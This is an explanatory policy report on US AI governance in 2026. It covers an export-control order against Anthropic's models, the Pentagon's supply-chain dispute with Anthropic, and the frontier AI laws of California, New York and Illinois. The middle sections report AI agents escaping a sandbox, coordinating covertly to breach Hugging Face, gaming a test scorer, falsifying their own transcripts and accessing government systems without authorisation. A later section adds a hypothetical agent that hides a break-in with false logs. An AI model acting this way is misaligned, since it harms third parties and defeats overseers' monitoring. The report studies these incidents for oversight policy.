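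The government's best argument is that Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Fable might be dangerous too if the public could easily get around its safeguards. Officials who heard on a Thursday night that the safeguards had failed couldn't be sure that the failure was minor. That uncertainty might justify taking the model offline for a few days while someone checked, but it is harder to see why the check needed more than two weeks.

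### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies it through regulations. Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other lets BIS require a licence when an export might end up with a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

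BIS can impose this requirement on one company through an is-informed letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally needs, and the government doesn't publish it. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to stop companies from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The order also relied on the "deemed exports" rule to cover people inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa studies controlled blueprints in San Francisco, the law treats the blueprints as exported to Canada. The rule does not apply to U.S. permanent residents.

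But someone who uses Fable doesn't examine its design. The user types a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. The order's treatment of ordinary users therefore depends on whether this exchange "releases" the model's technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access probably isn't an export. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, three BIS opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026, the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had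 that power.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written before the letter became public, he called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He thinks model weights fit export law well, because whoever has them can run the model. But a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users.

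Rozenshtein also suggests that the government could treat a model's answers as technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. This would avoid the problem of release, because Anthropic does send the model's answers to users. But most answers have nothing to do with weapons, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Fable's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

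The Harvard essay appeared after the letter leaked and finds little support in it for this theory. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or specifying which controlled items they might help someone build.

The government could also argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing it, because the model can be copied through distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers copy its models this way. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. The comparison is imperfect, because a copied model could be far more dangerous than one program's source code. But that seems a better reason to change the rule than to reinterpret it.

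The order was also much broader than the concern behind it. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some public basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement on those grounds is unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* likewise says that is-informed letters are familiar but that this one's breadth is unprecedented. It also notes that the same administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap a Biden-era AI export rule because of the burden on companies.

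These lawyers disagree less than the words "plausible" and "unprecedented" suggest, because Rozenshtein also doubts that using a model remotely is an export. The government could probably have legally stopped foreign nationals from handling the weights. Its ban on all foreign use had a much weaker legal basis, but judges often defer to the executive on national security and might have upheld it.

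No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it, but the case ended after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would have only a few hours to decide whether to obey.

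### Who decided, and what CAISI did

Lutnick signed the letters, but he doesn't seem to have been the main decision-maker. Transformer describes the order as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the President, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, also took part in the first discussions. None of the officials that Politico listed came from CAISI.

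CAISI had some involvement, though its tests had little influence. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Transformer reported that Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order.

The centre may have had more to do with the order's withdrawal. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming questions. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders could not check this account against a published assessment because the administration had stopped CAISI from releasing any. If the account is accurate, the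 government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed failure had led to the order.

Lutnick gave a different official reason for lifting the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also had political reasons to settle, as Bessent and Wiles had been pressing his department to help restore access, according to Transformer.

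The government may still have known something important that Anthropic didn't. According to Herrera and Nolan's account of the Post's reporting, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. If the agency had learned of a Chinese attempt to obtain Mythos, that would have been a much stronger reason for the order than Amazon's report. Only the federal government has this kind of knowledge about threats. But people outside the government can't tell whether such knowledge shaped the decision, and the finding that prompted it came from a private company's testers.

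### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI did not receive an export-control letter. Soon after the order against Anthropic, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. The official said any model that matched Mythos would have to go through the administration first.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon tested that policy. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would release the model first to selected, government-approved partners. Wingrove and Metz report that it did so at the administration's request. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks, which the government later approved. CAISI again seems to have had only a minor role, according to Transformer.

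The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the June order was simply an attack on Anthropic. It also shows a less disruptive way to get the same result. OpenAI could delay a model that few people had used, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers already relied on. If the government had asked Anthropic to start with selected partners before 9 June, it might have avoided the emergency.

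OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the export-control order had created "a de-facto licensing regime". The President's order of 2 June had left testing voluntary. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence under export law, and two weeks after that OpenAI was waiting for the government's approval, though no legal order required it.

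### The government as a customer

Anthropic was already in court against the government over another national security decision. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It rejected the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models because its terms barred using them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

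On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Herrera and Nolan say the government had never before given this label to a US company.

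Two courts have since reached different results:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Set the designation aside, 27 August | Upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September |
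| Later events | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the law did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no clear basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

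The appeals court in Washington was considering the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into Claude, as Anthropic had done, could count as manipulating the product even if the company's intentions were noble, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery, but the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that was honest about its restrictions.

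The case was still open in late November. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably grant one because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

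The Pentagon has a reasonable argument as a buyer, since an army can't easily plan around software that may refuse a lawful order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. But the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier, and it went further by restricting which products its contractors could use. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the government may call a company a supply-chain risk because the two disagree about how the government may use the company's product. The label therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are dangerous to anyone else.

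The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes it harder to trust the government as a regulator. When Commerce restricted Fable, Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The treatment of OpenAI and the earlier worries about China partly support his denial. Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the Pentagon's conduct, and no court has found that the Commerce Department had the same motive.

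Still, Anthropic was the only developer to receive a letter, and the government published nothing to explain why. An impartial regulator might have made the same decision, but it could have proved its impartiality more easily. Congress dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power by splitting the agency. A similar split would not be enough here, because Commerce and the Pentagon are already separate departments. Both answer to the same President, and several people who shaped the June order worked in the White House.

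### Speed and procedure

Speed is a strong argument for federal power. Anthropic's models were offline a little more than a day after Jassy raised the alarm. A state has no power over exports and no intelligence agency to warn it about foreign spies, and it would usually have to persuade a judge to stop a release. If Fable really had given thousands of people a working cyberweapon, a quick federal order could have prevented a lot of damage.

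But the government had also missed several chances to act earlier. It had known about Mythos since April and about Fable's planned release for some time, and it had helped test Fable's safeguards. The classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities wasn't due until August. Without an agreed standard, officials didn't object to the release and then gave the company 90 minutes to reverse it.

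The haste made the order clumsier. Amazon's report concerned Fable, but Anthropic also had to withdraw Mythos 5 from the partners who were using it to defend their systems. Rozenshtein warned that a control on model weights could keep out foreign nationals among the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's letter did cover these foreign employees. He exempted them two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

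The letter also did not explain what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, who could restore access, and whether the department had followed the notice procedures Congress attached to its power over emerging technologies. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered a classified meeting if necessary.

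That offer answers the main defence of the government's silence, which is that some of the evidence may have been too sensitive to publish, especially if it came from spying on China. Officials could still have shown the evidence to members of Congress in private. They could also have published the standard they were applying without revealing how they knew that Anthropic had failed to meet it.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should create a proper framework, and several bills have since proposed one. Such a process need not be slow. A law could let officials halt a release immediately for a few days, then require them to show the company their evidence and get an independent test before extending the order.

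The June events are a better argument for giving the federal government an emergency power than for taking powers away from the states. California's transparency law already applied to Anthropic and did not delay the order. If Congress had displaced every state AI law the year before, Lutnick would still have lacked an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one.

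## The AI agent intrusions of summer 2026 and who investigated them

Officials issued the June order because they feared what people might do with Anthropic's models. A month later, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test, without being asked to. That company noticed first, and about a week later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then decided which outsiders could examine the evidence. Governments played little visible part. When other agents interfered with government websites in Australia and the United States, officials heard about it from the developers, usually months later.

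### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They found Hugging Face users' login details already exposed online and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

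OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Roughly 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

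On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files the next day. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

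The two companies therefore identified the cause nine days after the break-in began, by comparing their findings. OpenAI's account of its response mentions the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike and several other private organisations, but no government agency.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found that agents in a hacking test were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

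Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had recognised in June what the agents were doing, but in July the managers responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand the importance of the messages, so the staff's technical expertise didn't help much.

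### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

OpenAI and METR published separate reports on the same day. OpenAI's report described the first signs in May, the attack, the damage to OpenAI's own network, the company's response and its plans for preventing another incident. CrowdStrike checked the main findings. METR's report, written with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and cooperated. Neither nonprofit saw OpenAI's report in advance or tried to confirm what it said.

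Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

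Their work changed the explanation of the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly because of faults in the test. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of those METR assessed contained some small-scale falsification. This tampering should worry future investigators, since transcripts are likely to be their main evidence.

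OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. METR also admits that, while editing, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. A government investigator with the legal power to demand records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

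The largest gap concerned training. OpenAI says agents already had access to a message board and the internet when it trained the research model that did most of the hacking. This raises the question of whether the model learned this conduct in training, but METR's remit did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

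This case weakens the claim that only the federal government has the expertise to deal with such risks. The researchers needed evaluation skill, computing power and OpenAI's permission, but not classified information. A federal or state agency could have hired people like them, though it would still have needed access to the transcripts. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified European Union authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports.

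The federal testing arrangement would probably have missed this model too, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records, starting on 23 July. A week later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions, according to PBS. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

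The first of these intrusions took place in April. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office, members of Congress complained that it had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. They also said the company had refused their requests for information, which a letter alone could not compel it to provide.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion. For its wider search, it had used software to flag transcripts with signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. In all four cases, an outside company had built the test, and Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had given it some. Anthropic also agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR.

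A government would struggle to search that many records without the company's help. Developers had more evidence than anyone else, but they did not necessarily know what was in it. Anthropic had held some of the records for months before it examined them.

### How governments found out

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September, according to a Guardian report summarised in UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the effect on privacy was minor and that the agent didn't appear to have obtained citizens' personal data. OpenAI's agents also reached websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission,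 according to *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026).

In the case involving the US State Department, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications this way, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

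Anthropic discovered the visa applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. MeriTalk reports that the New York Times dates them to between May and August 2026. If so, the earliest had gone unnoticed for at least four months. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would make the delay more than a year.

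Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic's review also found cases involving state and local governments. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached the department's crime centre. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, and the police made it public on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

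These are the known dates, using the Times's for the visa applications:

| Target | When it happened (2026) | When the developer found out | When the target learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after detecting the attack itself |
| Anthropic's first known target | April | Late July | By 30 July, if it was one of the two that replied |
| Services Australia | June | August | Mid-September |
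| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October |
| State Department | May to August | Late September | 8 October |

Hugging Face is the only target in the table known to have detected an attack before the developer did. It's a technology company with its own security staff, and the intrusion was large. A visa office would find it much harder to recognise 20 unfinished forms as the work of an AI agent, because people leave forms unfinished too.

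### What the British institute found

Britain's AI Security Institute, which has several times CAISI's budget, found similar conduct in its own tests. It reported on 4 August that a model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The institute had deliberately given the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, access to the internet, so it hadn't escaped from a sandbox.

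The institute ran the test itself and could examine the results, so it didn't have to wait for a developer's disclosure. This shows that a government body with enough access and skill can discover such behaviour. However, the institute could see only what a model did in the tests it ran. Only OpenAI could have seen its agents exchanging messages in May.

The comparison with the United States is uncertain because the known cases can't show how much the federal government knew. They are only the cases that companies, victims and evaluators chose to disclose. In June, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so American evaluators may have seen the same behaviour without the public hearing of it. An intelligence agency may also have detected one of the summer's intrusions and kept it secret to protect its methods.

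Federal agencies could also have been more useful if the source of the attack had been different. For several days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whether a criminal, a foreign government or a developer's mistake was responsible. The evidence that settled the question was in OpenAI's files. If the agent had been working for a foreign intelligence service, the National Security Agency might have been the best place to ask.

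### What a duty to report would change

According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the visa applications prompted the first action by the White House's Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October, the force said companies must disclose incidents immediately, but it named no penalty for failing to. Australia's plans go further. In November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including that it consider a legal duty to report AI incidents within a fixed time. It also plans to create an AI safety regulator.

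A duty like this would have helped Australia, where OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least two weeks before telling the government. It would have made less difference in Philadelphia. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip, and the police learned of it at most 11 days later, so even a one-hour reporting deadline would have left the police waiting more than two months. The duty would also have made less difference for the visa applications, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about them.

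Developers would therefore also need a duty to look for incidents. A law could require them to search their test records regularly and keep those records for investigators. Reports can also help, because companies can learn what to look for from each other's disclosures. Anthropic found its April intrusion only after OpenAI announced its own in July. If OpenAI had reported the misconduct it saw in May, and a regulator had passed on the warning, Anthropic might have started its search two months earlier.

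The law would have to cover minor incidents for that to work. Nobody outside OpenAI had suffered any known harm in May, so a rule that applied only after serious damage would have missed the most useful warning. But a rule that covered every odd thing an agent does could produce more reports than a small agency could handle. Someone skilled in evaluation would have to decide which ones mattered.

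Reports also have to reach the people affected. A federal office that kept them secret might help the State Department but would do little for Philadelphia's police. States could collect reports too, especially California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but a state would have more trouble dealing with an intrusion into a foreign government's systems.

American policy still relies largely on the companies' own arrangements. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised in talks with officials after the September accord to hire their outside auditors by the end of 2026. The White House said the companies also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance with the accord. Auditors who could read test records year-round might catch an agent's misconduct much earlier than investigators who arrive after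 an attack. The auditors would need access to research models as well as products, because a research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

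## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only state with a frontier AI law in force. Its law, SB 53, had applied since 1 January (CalMatters, 2025). New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its main duties for another year. All three laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a state office. They require very little technical expertise from the state, so a small office can administer them, but that office may not be able to tell a good safety framework from a bad one.

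### How three states came to share a text

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 largely put those recommendations into law. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

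New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 two months later, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

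New York copied California's law closely enough to end up with an outdated cross-reference. California's law keeps developers' internal risk summaries out of the public record by citing the section that requires them. New York moved that requirement to a different section, but its confidentiality clause still cites the section on published documents.

The California, New York and Illinois laws share their definitions and most of their publication duties. They differ mainly in deadlines, audits and the powers of the offices in charge. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template. The statutes mostly support the second description.

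### Who must publish what

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) almost word for word. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

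Press accounts sometimes get these figures wrong. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* applies the $500 million to the model's revenue instead of the company's. It also puts the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk at $1 million, but all three laws set it at $1 billion.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they decide that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they deal with risks from models they use internally. They must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

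Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The federal testing arrangement of June 2026 includes no equivalent reporting.

The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions, and the state can fine it for failing to follow them. State officials therefore don't need to know how much help a model can give with a pathogen before it becomes dangerous. But this discourages precise promises, because it is easier to fine a company for skipping a particular test it promised to run before each release than for failing to "take appropriate steps."

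The laws also make allowances for federal security work. California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Developers may, at their own discretion, redact material from what they publish if doing so protects national security, but they must explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

California and Illinois protect employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell state or federal authorities about a serious danger. New York's amended act has no such section.

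| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
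| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1m | $1m, then $3m for later ones | $1m, then $3m for later ones |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who pays for the office | No charge to developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept federal reporting standards | Yes | No explicit power |

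A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois until it has registered there, which means filing a statement that names its main owners and contacts and paying its share of the office's costs. This is somewhat like a licence, but neither act lists any safety grounds on which the office could refuse to register a developer. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very small for a company of that size.

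### A serious incident, state by state

The laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", a narrower category than the name suggests. It covers catastrophic harm that has happened and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

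Theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the country's most capable model without the developer having to report the theft under this heading. This gap is surprising in laws about catastrophic risk, and it leaves one of the main national security worries about frontier AI almost entirely to the federal government.

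Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses its own frontier model in all three states. At 9 am on Monday 5 June 2028, an engineer finds that an agent doing routine software work has broken into the controls of an Illinois waterworks and has been writing false logs that hide the break-in from the company's monitors. Nobody has been hurt, but the agent could have poisoned a city's water. This would probably count as a critical safety incident under the clause on deception.

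If the agent can still reach the controls, lives may be at immediate risk. In that case, all three laws give the company until 9 am on Tuesday to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. It has until 9 am on Thursday to report to New York's office and to the Illinois agency and attorney general. It has until 20 June to report to California, though it might as well send everyone the same report on Thursday.

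The incident report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state offices must review it and may pass it to the federal government.

None of the three acts lets the offices demand the agent's transcripts, search the company's computers or switch the model off, though New York could write a rule requiring more information after an incident. The acts also don't require anyone to tell the waterworks, and the public can't obtain the report under public records laws.

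In Illinois, the incident would probably come up again at the company's next annual audit, when the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own procedure for such incidents. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

If the company hid the incident until August, the three attorneys general could each seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The total of $3 million would be 0.15 per cent of its revenue. If it had broken all three laws before, the maximum would rise to $7 million. Breaking its own framework could bring separate penalties. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

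### The offices behind the laws

Developers file their reports with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. The centre is a sensible place to report an attack on a waterworks, but its staff may have more trouble judging whether a model has deceived its developer, because that takes skill in evaluating models.

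California's Department of Technology must make recommendations each year on whether the law's definitions still cover the most advanced models. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it must consider the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes an online form and information sessions for collecting those views. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to make any changes to the law.

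New York's office will have more power. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has long experience getting information from large companies. The office can write rules and consider new reporting requirements, including a duty to send it safety frameworks directly. Its staff may know little about AI at first, but the act gives the office a way to pay for AI expertise.

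A New York office of 20 people would cost $7 million a year at the $350,000 per person that the Institute for Progress budgeted for CAISI. If seven large developers split this equally, each would pay $1 million, or less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The numbers of staff and developers are hypothetical, but a state could probably afford an office with almost half as much funding as CAISI has now. Finding 20 qualified people would be harder, because the companies and the federal government also want to hire them.

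Illinois also charges developers for the cost of running its law. California's law has no such charge, so its offices depend on the state budget.

California has used outside expertise mainly to design its policy. Besides the governor's working group, advocacy groups helped shape SB 53. A California Senate analysis lists three sponsors, including Encode and the Secure AI Project. Minnesota similarly relied on an outsider in 1969, when it needed radiation limits for its reactor permit. Outside experts can help a state decide what to require, but the state needs people on staff who can understand an urgent incident report.

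SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A group of 14 people, four of them from universities and other research institutions, would design it. The cluster might eventually give researchers in California the computing power to study advanced models independently. The plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well California's reporting system works. Individual reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. Even a summary with no incidents would prove little, because the definition excludes many incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

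### Accepting federal rules instead

If the federal government creates its own system for reporting incidents, California can let developers use that instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to address catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's. The federal standards don't have to require reports to California. Once a developer tells the office that it intends to use them, it satisfies the state's reporting rules by following the federal ones.

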